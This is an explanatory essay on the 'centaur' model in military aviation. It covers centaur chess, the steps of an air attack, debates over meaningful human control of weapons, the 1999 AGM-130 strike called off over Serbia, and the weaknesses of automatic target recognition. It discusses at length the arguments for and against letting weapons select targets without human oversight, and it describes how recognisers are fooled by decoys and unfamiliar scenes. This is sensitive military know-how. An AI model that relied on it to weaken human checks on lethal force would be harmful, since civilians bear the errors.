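# The centaur model in military aircraft: what machines do and what humans decide

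## What the centaur model is and how an air attack is divided into steps

In military aviation, the centaur model divides the work of an attack between people and machines. Machines do the fast and repetitive parts: searching the ground with a sensor, recognising and following what it finds, and calculating a shot. People lead and make the judgments that depend on context, above all whether to strike, although some writers on air warfare expect machines to take the lead. The name comes from the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth and reached the military through chess, where players used it for a person and a computer playing as one side.

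### The chess teams behind the name

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. In 1998, in León, Spain, he played a match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which each player used a chess program of his choice on a PC at the board. Kasparov called this format Advanced Chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls that the programs helped both players avoid tactical blunders, so they could concentrate on strategy. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3 because Topalov's program cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

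In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and computers. Human-machine teams dominated even the strongest computers, including Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. The winners were two American amateurs with three ordinary computers, who finished ahead of grandmasters with better hardware. Kasparov attributed their win to a better process, in which they steered their computers to look deeply into the positions that mattered.

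Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied the idea to war. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) advised militaries to follow the example of centaur chess. He called machine intelligence "brittle" because software can outperform people at a narrow task and then fail badly in conditions its programmers didn't plan for. People are slower and less precise, but they cope with ambiguity. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) used the term "centaur warfighting" for combining humans and machines in decisions to attack, and wrote that the best chess players in the world were human-machine teams.

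In a footnote to the same report, Scharre concedes that when a player has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human adds nothing to the computer and may introduce errors. He expected this time limit to grow as computers improved, until the human added nothing however long the game lasted.

Correspondence chess is a good test of that prediction because the rules allow engines (chess-playing programs) and players can spend days on a move. Leaving aside a clerical slip and the games of a player who seems to have forfeited, The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counted one ordinary win in 120 games in the world championship final that ended in 2022. For the next final, Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) lists 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins came from the sudden death of one of the players, and ten people share the title.

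Jon Edwards, who won the 2022 final, argues in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (Edwards, 2023) that people inspired and directed the long plans in his recent games while computers checked them, because engines are weak at long-term planning within fixed pawn structures. He is gloomier in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), where he describes slow manoeuvring of this kind as perhaps the main hope people have left. His example is a four-step plan against a Russian opponent. He completed the first two steps, but the third would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which allows a draw under the rules. He tried another path, but the game was still drawn.

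These draws do not prove that the human is useless. No engine enters these events alone, and if both sides already play close to perfectly, there may be nothing left to win. A 2017 freestyle tournament allows a more direct comparison. An engine came first and the best centaur third, but this is only one tournament.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) studied the question by simulation instead. It paired Maia, a chess program trained to imitate a strong amateur, with Leela, a chess program that learned by playing itself. When the two proposed different moves, a third program, the "manager", picked one. With partners of similar strength, Maia alone scored 0.40 against a fixed opponent (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw) and Leela alone scored 0.35, while the team with its best realistic manager scored 0.54. The team's advantage shrank as stronger versions of Leela were used, and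 it disappeared at the two largest gaps in strength. Yet a manager that could simulate the rest of the game, an ability the realistic managers lacked, still found moves where the weaker partner was right. Those moves were few but very consequential, and the realistic managers could not identify them. Maia is a stand-in for a person, and a person might know their own strengths better.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) distinguishes two ways a machine can help a human, augmentation and synergy. Write P(H) for the human's performance, P(A) for the machine's and P(H+A) for the team's. The machine augments the human if P(H+A) − P(H) is positive. Synergy requires P(H+A) to exceed the larger of P(H) and P(A). A trial in which pilots do better with a machine than without one therefore shows augmentation, but it doesn't show whether the machine would have done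 even better on its own. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that once a machine is far stronger at a particular choice, a person who intervenes is more likely to make that choice worse than better. The useful human work then moves to setting goals and handling exceptions.

So centaur chess can no longer serve as evidence that a human improves every decision. It was always an odd model for war, because both players see the whole board and the rules define winning. Kasparov calls chess a "100 percent information game" and contrasts it with poker. A pilot works from a sensor picture that may be wrong, and no rule sets the value of destroying a particular truck. The chess results are most relevant to the parts of an attack where everyone agrees on the aim and the difficulty lies in calculation. Dividing an attack into steps helps show which parts those are.

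### Six steps, one truck

American forces divide an attack on a target that appears during a mission into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In an invented example, an aircraft is patrolling over farmland in wartime when its infrared camera picks up a long, warm vehicle under trees at the edge of a village. The enemy hides truck-mounted rocket launchers in the district, but local contractors also drive truck-mounted rigs for drilling wells.

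The find step is the search for possible targets. Software can scan far more imagery than a crew could watch, and it draws boxes around warm shapes. Directing a person's attention to an object this way, often with a label or a rank, is called cueing. The crew still has to decide whether the object is worth the aircraft's time. They might also consider what the software didn't flag, which is harder because the display doesn't show it.

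Fixing the vehicle means establishing where it is and what it is. A computer is much better than a person at turning a spot in an image into coordinates, and it can compare the vehicle's outline with the types it has learned. Someone who knows about the wells should judge whether the label makes sense in this place. Tracking begins when the truck drives off. Software keeps its position up to date, and does this well until the truck goes under a bridge with two others. It may then be unclear whether a truck that comes out is the one being tracked.

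The "target" step covers planning and approving the attack. A machine can do the chess-like work of matching a weapon to the vehicle, estimating the blast and working out which aircraft could arrive first. A person has to decide whether the attack is permitted and worth its likely harm. This requires checking the rules of engagement (the orders that state when and against whom a force may use its weapons) and finding out who is in the nearest houses.

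An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target. A computer usually guides the weapon once it has left the aircraft, so the crew's remaining job is to watch for any change since the approval and stop the attack if the weapon still allows it. In the last step, assessment, image software can compare the scene before and after the strike and report that the vehicle has burned. Someone must then judge whether to strike again and whether the vehicle was a launcher in the first place. An earlier mistake can easily go unnoticed at this step, because a burnt launcher and a burnt drilling rig may look much the same from several kilometres up.

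### Four claims inside "the system found a launcher"

Much confusion about these systems comes from failing to distinguish detection, recognition, identification and the decision to attack. Detection means that the sensor has picked out an object from the background. Recognition assigns the object to a class, such as a large truck with a long load. Identification narrows this to a specific type and a side, such as an enemy rocket launcher rather than a drilling rig or a friendly launcher. The decision to attack differs from the other three because no fact about the vehicle is enough to settle it. Even if the truck is an enemy launcher, the strike might be wrong because the crew may have abandoned it, a family may be sheltering beside it, or a commander may want to follow it back to the depot.

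Automatic target recognition is software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to types such as tank, launcher or fighter. It covers detection, recognition and part of identification. If it labels the truck "launcher, 90 percent", the figure reflects how well the image fits what the software learned about launchers. A drilling rig may also get a high figure if the developers never showed the software one. A tired operator with a busy screen and the truck about to reach the trees could misread the figure as a 90 percent chance that the strike is justified.

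### Who holds the decision

Who answers these questions depends on command and control, the arrangement of authority and communications through which commanders direct their forces. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe how much this varies in attacks from the air. For a fixed target planned in advance, lawyers, staff and commanders may decide before take-off, and the pilot carries out their decision. If a threat appears during the mission, the pilot may have to decide alone and very quickly. When aircraft are supporting troops, a qualified controller on the ground may have the main responsibility. In fights between aircraft beyond visual range, the pilot may have only seconds to decide, and everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and processors.

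A second distinction is the order in which the human and the machine act. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can supervise the machine and step in. The usual names for weapons reflect a similar distinction. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that steers itself to a truck the pilot chose, attacks only targets or groups of targets that a person has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

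These positions matter to Scharre because they affect how much damage a faulty system can do. He measures a system's "damage potential" by how dangerous its task is and the time between the start of a failure and a human correction. With a human in the loop, a faulty system has to stop for approval before each engagement. With a human on the loop, it may attack several wrong targets before the supervisor understands the problem. If nobody can intervene, it could in the extreme case keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition.

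Scharre also splits the human's job into three roles. The essential operator makes the weapon work, for instance by steering it. The moral agent judges whether force is right in this case. The fail-safe stops the weapon when it malfunctions or when circumstances change. Scharre's example is the crew of an American jet who filled all three roles within seconds when they called off a strike over Serbia in 1999. A person can also fill some of the roles without the others. The crew that drops a satellite-guided bomb is no longer an essential operator after release, because the bomb needs no steering, but they remain moral agents and fail-safes if they can see the target area and send the bomb an abort command. Scharre thinks machines can take over the operator's role in many systems, often with better accuracy, but that the other two roles will be far harder to automate.

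Scharre's simplest working example is C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), a gun system that protects American bases. A network of radars detects and tracks incoming rounds, and a computer aims the guns. The system also draws a "Do Not Engage" sector around each friendly aircraft. The operator confirms that the track is a rocket or mortar round, checks that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses the button that authorises fire. A mortar round is typically in the air for less than a minute, so the operator has very little time, but the guns do not fire until the button is pressed. He likens the operator to a circuit breaker in financial markets, because the system cannot repeat a mistake in the next engagement without the operator's approval.

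C-RAM is an easy case for the centaur model. Mortar rounds carry no people, so the human has little to weigh as moral agent, and the main danger is hitting a friendly aircraft. But a large salvo could arrive faster than anyone can approve shots, so at least 30 countries have defensive systems with a mode in which the weapon fires without waiting for approval and the operator only supervises. Scharre compares this situation to fast chess in a footnote.

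### When pressing the button counts as control

Horowitz and Scharre use a thought experiment to show why having a human in the loop may accomplish nothing. A person sits in a room and presses a button that fires a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. Although a human fires every shot, no one would say that this person controls the weapon.

The C-RAM operator's situation is uncomfortably similar to the one in that room. The difference is that the operator checks before pressing the button, and how useful that check is depends on the information available. If the screen shows only the radars' processed results, the operator can catch a lapse in procedure but will struggle to catch an error in the radar data. Scharre adds that training matters as much as design, because operators who have learned to trust the system without question are in the loop in name only.

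Horowitz and Scharre set three conditions for human control to be meaningful:

1. The people who use the weapon make informed, conscious decisions about its use.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

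Horowitz and Scharre wrote these partly to oppose a stricter proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of autonomous weapons. The committee wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that hardly anyone in the history of war has met such a standard. Since the catapult, people have fired at things they could not fully see, using projectiles they could not recall. They would accept a missile that cannot be recalled if the person who launches it understands how it will behave.

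The reply is fair but has limits. Horowitz and Scharre start from the premise that a workable definition must not rule out weapons that militaries already use without controversy, so current practice meets their definition almost automatically. They also don't specify how much information is "enough". The committee demands time to deliberate, but none of the three conditions does, so a fighter pilot with a few seconds and only processed sensor data still counts as being in control. For the truck at the edge of the village, the conditions don't specify whether the crew could approve the strike from a label and a set of coordinates or would first need to look at the houses.

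## A strike called off over Serbia in 1999 and the arguments for human responsibility

On 17 April 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, an American crew was attacking the coordinates of an enemy radar when they saw a church seconds before impact and had to decide whether to continue. Scharre uses this strike to illustrate his three roles, and it is also a good case for testing the main arguments for keeping a human responsible.

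### Twelve seconds

Mike Pietrucha, a US Air Force colonel and former F-15E instructor, was one of the aircrew who later reviewed the tape of the 1999 mission over Serbia. *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That* (Pietrucha, 2015) recounts how two F-15E Strike Eagles, two-seat attack jets, set out to attack a TPS-63, a mobile early-warning radar. They carried the AGM-130, a rocket-boosted 2,000-pound bomb with an infrared camera in its nose. One crew launched its weapon at coordinates from the Air Operations Center, the headquarters that directs the flying. The weapons system officer, who sits behind the pilot, watched the camera's picture on a cockpit screen and could steer the weapon by radio.

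As the weapon came close, the crew still hadn't found a radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared. They made out a tower, and then one of them said it was a church. They looked over the surroundings, and with three seconds left the officer said "I'm ditching in this field" and steered the weapon into empty ground several hundred metres away. The reviewers could not positively identify a radar on the tape, but the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church was unmistakable.

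Software in this attack at most kept the weapon on course, and no machine decided anything about the target. FAS (1998), a news item on the Federation of American Scientists site, quotes an F-15E officer on the newer, satellite-steered AGM-130. Officers used to concentrate on the weapon for its whole flight, which might last two minutes or more. With satellite steering, he said, they could more or less forget about it until 40 seconds before impact. Doke, reporting during the 1999 campaign, describes crews aiming the weapon by satellite coordinates and redirecting it late in its flight, once ground features were clearer. If the weapon over Serbia flew this way, the officer had perhaps 40 seconds to watch it closely. He had a usable picture for only the last 12 seconds, and he took nine of those to decide.

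For Scharre, the crew were essential operators because they steered the weapon, moral agents because they judged that destroying the radar wasn't worth hitting a church, and fail-safes because they broke off when the facts differed from what they expected. Their role as operators is the least convincing of the three. If the AGM-130 could hold a course to its coordinates, it needed the officer only for the final correction. The coordinates were the problem, either because someone had got them wrong or because a mobile radar had moved, so better steering would only have made the weapon more likely to hit the wrong place.

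If the crew had instead dropped a bomb guided only by coordinates, with no camera or radio link, they could not have watched the target or redirected the bomb after release. The last human judgment about the target would have been made by staff at the Air Operations Center before the jets arrived. The bomb could have worked perfectly and destroyed the church. A view of the target and an abort command would have helped only if the crew had time to use them. Scharre cautions in a footnote that the pressures that lead militaries to automate steering could also interfere with this.

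Pietrucha tells the story to argue that fighters will still need people on board, but it doesn't quite show that. The officer was watching a video feed from a weapon some distance away, and someone in a building could have watched the same feed. War on the Rocks' *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future*, a reply to his article, grants that the pilot is an aircraft's greatest cognitive advantage but rejects his assumption that an uncrewed fighter must do everything for itself. Pietrucha's argument about the radio link is stronger. He puts the delay in flying an aircraft remotely at up to three seconds, which was all the time the officer had left, and notes that an enemy can attack the connection.

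Something similar happened two weeks later, when Pietrucha led a mission on which all four aircraft in his flight found a church in the crosshairs and ditched their weapons. Four more aircraft in the same strike found a private car and a busload of nuns, and took their bombs home. But aircrew retell such stories because they end well, and the stories are no guide to how often a crew mistook something else in a fuzzy picture for the radar they expected.

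### The duty to cancel an attack

The legal case for human control rests largely on Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Distinction, in Article 48, means forces may direct attacks only against military objectives. Proportionality, in Article 51, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Under the precautions in Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts distinction and proportionality as binding.

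The crew over Serbia did almost exactly what the duty to cancel requires. If the bomb had been guided only by coordinates, no one could have seen in time that the strike should be cancelled. The case therefore seems to support the view that these rules need a person who understands the scene.

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues that critics of autonomous weapons exaggerate how much understanding the law requires. Distinguishing lawful targets, he points out, usually depends on things anyone can see. Soldiers may attack a person in enemy uniform whatever that person intends, and must spare one who raises his hands or waves a white flag. Aircrew can surrender by waggling their aircraft's wings and, if possible, opening the cockpit. Heller sees no reason why software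 could not learn to recognise such signs. Presumably it could also learn to recognise an Orthodox church, and a weapon programmed to turn away when it found no radar might have spared this one without human intervention.

Proportionality is harder to automate. Pietrucha thinks the crew would probably have ditched the weapon even if they had found the radar right beside the church, because the consequences of hitting a church outweighed the gain. Heller agrees that machines will struggle to estimate military advantage and to judge when harm is excessive. There is no common scale, for instance, for comparing a destroyed tank with damage to infrastructure that civilians depend on. But he doubts that soldiers do much better, and notes that many military lawyers have wondered whether people can apply the test. He also uses Article 57 against his opponents. He argues that because it requires constant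 care to spare civilians, a state that had an autonomous weapon would be obliged to use it if it harmed fewer civilians than soldiers would.

Both sides can find support in the wording. The protocol places the duty to verify on people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The clause on cancelling doesn't specify who or what must detect that the facts have changed, so a machine could do it. An attack is much harder to reconcile with Article 57 if a last check was feasible and nobody arranged for one.

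### Who answers for a mistake

If the weapon had hit the church, investigators could have asked the officer what he saw and asked the operations centre where it got the coordinates. Pietrucha's colleagues watched the tape partly to learn whether their own command had blundered. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that an autonomous weapon would leave nobody to hold responsible, a problem known as the responsibility gap. Its programmers could reply that they had warned of its limits, its commander could say that he had no way to predict its choice of target, and punishing the machine would make no sense. Sparrow concluded that using a weapon is unethical if nobody can fairly be blamed for a wrongful death it causes. The gap is a particular problem in criminal law, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge.

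Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that international law fails to cover autonomous weapons because it governs human decisions. His example is a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that flew into a field near Bakhmut two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers. People chose the area, and according to a Ukrainian drone maker, AI identified the targets in it. He wants new rules that cover more than any individual's intent.

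Heller replies that autonomous weapons do not decide anything. They carry out targeting rules that people wrote, so whenever one kills, a human has decided to kill. He also rejects a related argument from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which holds that an attacker's intent should connect directly to a specific result, such as hitting a particular vehicle at a particular place and time. He says this standard would require militaries to give up weapons and tactics that hardly anyone has objected to. For example, the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, pursues any submarine within its range after a helicopter crew drops it, and barrage fire fills an area without aiming at anything in particular.

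Heller can point to a person behind every shot, but that person may have done nothing wrong. Someone who approved attacks on "radars of this type" is hardly to blame for the loss of one particular church. In 1999, too, probably nobody would have committed a crime if the operations centre had made an honest mistake and the picture had stayed blurred. The crew's presence did not close this gap in responsibility, but it did mean that somebody had seen the target before impact and could explain the decision.

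The political theorist Elke Schwarz would shift the discussion away from legal compliance. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) holds that responsibility in war remains a human affair. She wants people to ask whether their current actions are likely to make the future more violent.

### When the plan doesn't fit

Scharre's main argument is that people are a safeguard because they can disregard an instruction that makes no sense. If the target coordinates turn out to be those of their own base, they will assume somebody made an error, while a machine will do whatever its programmers told it to. He cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false.

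The strike over Serbia supports this argument better than it supports any of the others, because the crew had to deal with a target that nobody had told them to expect. Programmed rules cover only the surprises that someone thought of beforehand. A programmer could have set the weapon to divert unless it recognised a TPS-63, and could have added a list of churches with a safe distance around each, but the busload of nuns would have needed another rule.

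Software also makes different mistakes from people. Researchers have tricked image-recognition programs into taking a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle. So a weapon that made fewer errors than people on average might still make some that almost anyone would catch. That is a reason to combine people and software even when the software has the better record.

A human fail-safe needs the means to act. The 1999 crew had a live picture and could discuss it with each other. They could still control the weapon, and an empty field was within reach. Over a town, the officer would have had no good place to divert a 2,000-pound bomb three seconds before impact.

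### Dignity

The argument from dignity would hold even if machines never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, held that even a machine more accurate than a human cannot do justice to the gravity of using force against people, and that a human should decide afresh each time. Other critics say that an autonomous weapon reduces its victim to a data point.

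The strike over Serbia hardly tests this argument. The crew spared a building, and Pietrucha doesn't mention anyone inside it. The people whose dignity was at stake were the radar's operators, if there were any, and the crew had set out to attack their radar without knowing anything about them. Heller objects more generally that the people under a bomber at 25,000 feet are just as faceless to its crew, and that the victim of a distant weapon can't know whether a human or a machine fired it. A defender could answer that the bomber's crew at least know they are about to kill. Heller doubts that their awareness is any more immediate than that of a commander who activates an autonomous weapon.

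Heller's more basic objection is that the argument would forbid autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians, so more civilians would die because of the principle. Sparrow, who thinks these weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy, concedes that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for using them anyway. Heller admits that no evidence will persuade someone who refuses to concede this.

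### How good the humans are

Arguments for human judgment usually assume someone who sees accurately, reasons calmly, keeps fear and anger out of it and acts on what he has concluded. Heller's central charge, which he supports with a large body of psychological research, is that no such person exists. In one experiment, trained officers from a ship's air-defence team judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios. They gave too much weight to the order in which evidence arrived, and they recalled more of the information that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers were as biased as trainees. In another study, 59 percent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants. Heller finds little sign that training removes such biases.

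Two of his real cases closely resemble the one involving the church in Serbia. In 2015 American forces mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan for a Taliban base and killed dozens of civilians. They had taken the hospital's arches as confirmation because a nearby Taliban base had similar ones, although arches are common in the region. In Afghanistan in 2021, the American military expected a suicide attack from a car of a certain make and model. Drone operators discounted signs that they were watching a different car, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

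The crew over Serbia could have made the same error. Their headquarters had told them to expect a radar, they had very little time, and the first thing they saw clearly was a tower. People who badly wanted to find a radar might have looked no further. Perhaps the second person in the cockpit prevented the mistake, or perhaps the church was easy to recognise.

Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger, offers his own mistake as evidence in *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In August 2009, his platoon had been fighting in the mountains of Afghanistan for twenty hours and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander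 that the decision and the responsibility were his.

Software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, he writes, but he still wants a human to make such decisions, with the software only informing them. In his view, close combat on the ground depends on working out what people intend. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks more data and computing power will not give a machine the judgment to tell which.

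His own error doesn't fit this conclusion well. It seems to have been a failure to establish who was where more than a misreading of someone's intentions, and he expects machines to help with that kind of problem. So the story supports dividing the work between people and machines more than it supports trusting human judgment. His commander also knew at once who had made the decision, which is the kind of clarity that defenders of human responsibility hope to keep.

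Heller would replace "meaningful human control" with what he calls "meaningful human certification". He argues that the people who program and activate an autonomous weapon make their choices before combat begins, so stress and haste distort those choices less. The strike called off over Serbia is a problem for this proposal. The staff who supplied the coordinates presumably worked in calmer conditions than the crew did, but the crew made the right decision because they had newer information, which matters when a target such as a radar can move.

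### Replies to Heller

Three scholars answered Heller in an online symposium of the *Harvard National Security Journal*, which he closed in May 2025. His *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* quotes their objections at length. Schwarz and Neil Renic expect systems that use AI throughout an attack to suffer from incomplete or incorrect data, and warn that the companies selling these systems have an interest in overstating their abilities. Schwarz and Renic also doubt that programming a weapon in advance is morally the same as deciding in the moment to kill.

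Marta Bo objects that an accuracy rate from a test sample may be a poor guide to how software will perform in new circumstances, and that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. She also thinks Heller is asking the wrong question. Because armed forces mostly combine people with machines, she thinks the question should be how they combine them and what follows from it.

Heller answers that his standard is relative. A state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon would obey the law there at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks weapons could meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, though in dense cities that may take decades or never happen. He adds that soldiers also face situations they weren't trained for, and that no exercise can give them a realistic fear of death. He accepts that people tend to trust machines too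 readily, but says that where a machine's recommendations are accurate, the problem is the person who overrides them. He therefore wants humans in the loop only when the weapon is not trustworthy.

This rule is of limited help because somebody has to know in advance which situation they are in. The crew over Serbia had no evident reason to distrust their coordinates until twelve seconds before impact. Bo's question fits that strike better. The operations centre, the weapon and the crew were already a team of people and machines, and the church survived because the last check came late and used different information from the first.

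### Where recognition may be enough

Sparrow and Adam Henschke point out that in some settings every object of a certain type is a lawful target. If all the submarines of one class belong to the enemy and no civilians are near, a human has little left to judge once a weapon can reliably recognise that class. The American CAPTOR mine worked on this principle in the Cold War. It lay in deep water, listened for the sound of Soviet submarines and fired a torpedo at any that came within range. Even Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over the open ocean and in structured airspace.

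The objection is sound where it applies, but it covers less of air warfare than one might think. Every TPS-63 radar in Yugoslav service was presumably a lawful target in April 1999, but recognising one would not have settled whether the strike was acceptable if the radar stood beside a church. The surroundings have to be simple too, and someone has to judge in advance that they will stay simple for as long as the weapon is searching.

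In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Heller cites this as a case of human bias, since the captain had come to believe the aircraft was hostile and disregarded the suggestion that it was civilian. The case also shows that an aircraft approaching a warship at sea may be civilian.

Some scholars of law and ethics would therefore vary the required human control according to what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. By default, a person would select each target, perhaps from a list suggested by software, and any exception would need international agreement. For defences that shoot only at incoming rockets and shells, it might be enough for a person to supervise and be able to veto an attack. For targets planned in advance, the machine could select and a person would confirm that nothing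 had changed. This might also be acceptable in empty places such as the high seas. Weapons that search an area for a long time, operate in swarms or rely on learned behaviour would generally need closer control. A weapon that chooses and attacks targets with no further human involvement would not be allowed, unless the time and area were so narrow that a person had in effect made the choice.

This scheme handles the simple settings without treating all air attacks as simple, but it doesn't specify when a person must confirm the target, which was the most important detail in the strike over Serbia. Because the radar was a planned target, a person might only have had to confirm that nothing had changed. If the crew had confirmed this before launch, they would have done so in good faith and been wrong. Their actual check was useful because they made it in the last twelve seconds, when they could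 see the church and still turn the weapon away.

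## Automatic target recognition in the Apache Longbow radar and the Brimstone missile

The Apache Longbow radar and the Brimstone missile, both designed in the 1990s, use software to recognize certain types of target. The radar, carried on the American Apache helicopter, sorts and ranks the objects it detects, and the crew chooses among them. The British Brimstone missile can search an area for vehicles by itself, but the Royal Air Force (RAF) later had a laser seeker added so that a person could mark the target.

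### From an echo to a label

Both systems use millimetre-wave radar, which works through smoke, fog and cloud. Most published research on automatic target recognition concerns a related sensor, synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected as the aircraft moves. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of that research, treats everything after detection as a single task, classification.

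The simplest way to classify an object is to compare it with a library of known types and report the best match. Neural networks instead learn the differences between types from examples, but they too are limited to the types included in those examples.

Each match comes with a score, and the developer or operator sets a confidence threshold above which the software reports the object. A low threshold misses few launchers but flags many tractors and drilling rigs. With the same sensor and software, raising it reduces these false reports but misses more launchers. The right setting therefore depends on how the reports will be used. A commander looking for launchers that may fire tonight can accept many false reports if a person will check each one. A missile that acts on its own label needs a much higher threshold, and it will miss more targets as a result.

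### Twenty launchers among a thousand vehicles

Suppose an aircraft surveys a district with 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are rocket launchers. Its software finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other vehicles. It therefore produces 18 true cues and about 20 false ones, so fewer than half of its cues point to launchers.

In this hypothetical example, a person then reviews each cue and accepts 95 percent of the true ones. A careful reviewer also rejects 90 percent of the false cues, while a hurried one rejects only 20 percent.

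| Reviewer | Launchers approved | Other vehicles approved | Share of approved targets that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 19.6 | 48% |
| Careful | 17.1 | 2.0 | 90% |
| Hurried | 17.1 | 15.7 | 52% |

The hurried reviewer barely improves on the software, even though a human approves every target. A commander who counted only destroyed launchers would not notice this, because both reviewers approve the same number of launchers. Neither reviewer can recover the two launchers that the software missed.

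The general formula is short. Let b be the share of vehicles that are launchers, s the share of launchers that the software finds, and f the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags. Let a be the share of true cues that the person accepts and r the share of false cues that the person accepts. The share of approved targets that are real is then

b·s·a / (b·s·a + (1 − b)·f·r)

The value of b is easy to overlook, and it depends on the district, not on the software or the reviewer. If the district held only 2 launchers, even the careful reviewer's approvals would be right only 46 percent of the time. If it held 200, the hurried reviewer's approvals would be right 93 percent of the time. A good record on a battlefield full of tanks is therefore weak evidence of how accurate approvals would be in a district where launchers are rare.

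Like the C-RAM operator, the careful reviewer needs more information than the radar's processed picture. How readily people accept cues under pressure has to be measured in experiments. The example also makes the generous assumption that the 90 percent and 2 percent figures stay the same wherever the aircraft flies.

### When the ground, the angle or the vehicle is new

MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles, has been the usual test of radar recognition for more than 25 years. Neural networks now score about 99 percent on it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image, where the vehicle is, and trained a network on the strip of ground that remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing, because it had learned the distinctive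 background that appeared with each type of vehicle. Researchers had been warning about this flaw in MSTAR since 2004.

A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, has images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained a network on the two simplest scenes, sandstone and bare soil. It was right 96.8 percent of the time on new images from those scenes, but only 22.8 percent of the time on images from a factory, a town and woodland. Blanking out most of the background raised the second figure to 30.8 percent, so the surroundings had been misleading the network, but they can't account for the whole drop. A second network, which other researchers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images, was right only 16.8 percent of the time on the unfamiliar scenes.

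Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those in the training images. With the number of training images held constant, accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. An air force that collected its radar images of a vehicle from high overhead may therefore have a poor library for recognizing it from a low-flying aircraft.

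Shaya's last experiment is the most worrying for targeting. The network was trained on images at the test angle for most vehicle types but not for a few. At a 45-degree gap, it recognised those few only 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had images at that angle. It misidentified most of them as types it had been trained on at that angle. Armed forces are likely to have similarly uneven libraries, with many images of their own vehicles and few of vehicles that local contractors have recently improvised.

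These are hard tests. Many of the 40 civilian models look alike, and a military system that only has to tell a tank from a truck has an easier job. It could also leave doubtful objects unlabelled. But a change of scenery alone caused the drop from 96.8 to 22.8 percent, and an operator who had seen only the first figure would not have known to expect it.

Developers cannot put an enemy launcher on a test range and image it from every side, so they often train recognisers on simulated radar images. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a common problem called dataset shift, in which the training images differ too much from real ones, partly because simulators simplify the physics. It proposes mixing images from two simulators built on different assumptions, in the hope that together they will cover more of what a real radar records.

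Decoys are a harder problem because the enemy designs them to defeat the software. A dummy launcher only has to reproduce the features the software relies on, and a net or some extra metal may be enough to make a real one look like something else. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* includes changes of shape, partial concealment, jamming and deliberate manipulation of the image among the conditions a recogniser should withstand. A person can help by considering behaviour rather than shape, and might ask why a valuable launcher has stood in an open field for two days with no crew and no tyre tracks.

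### The Longbow crew and its ranked list

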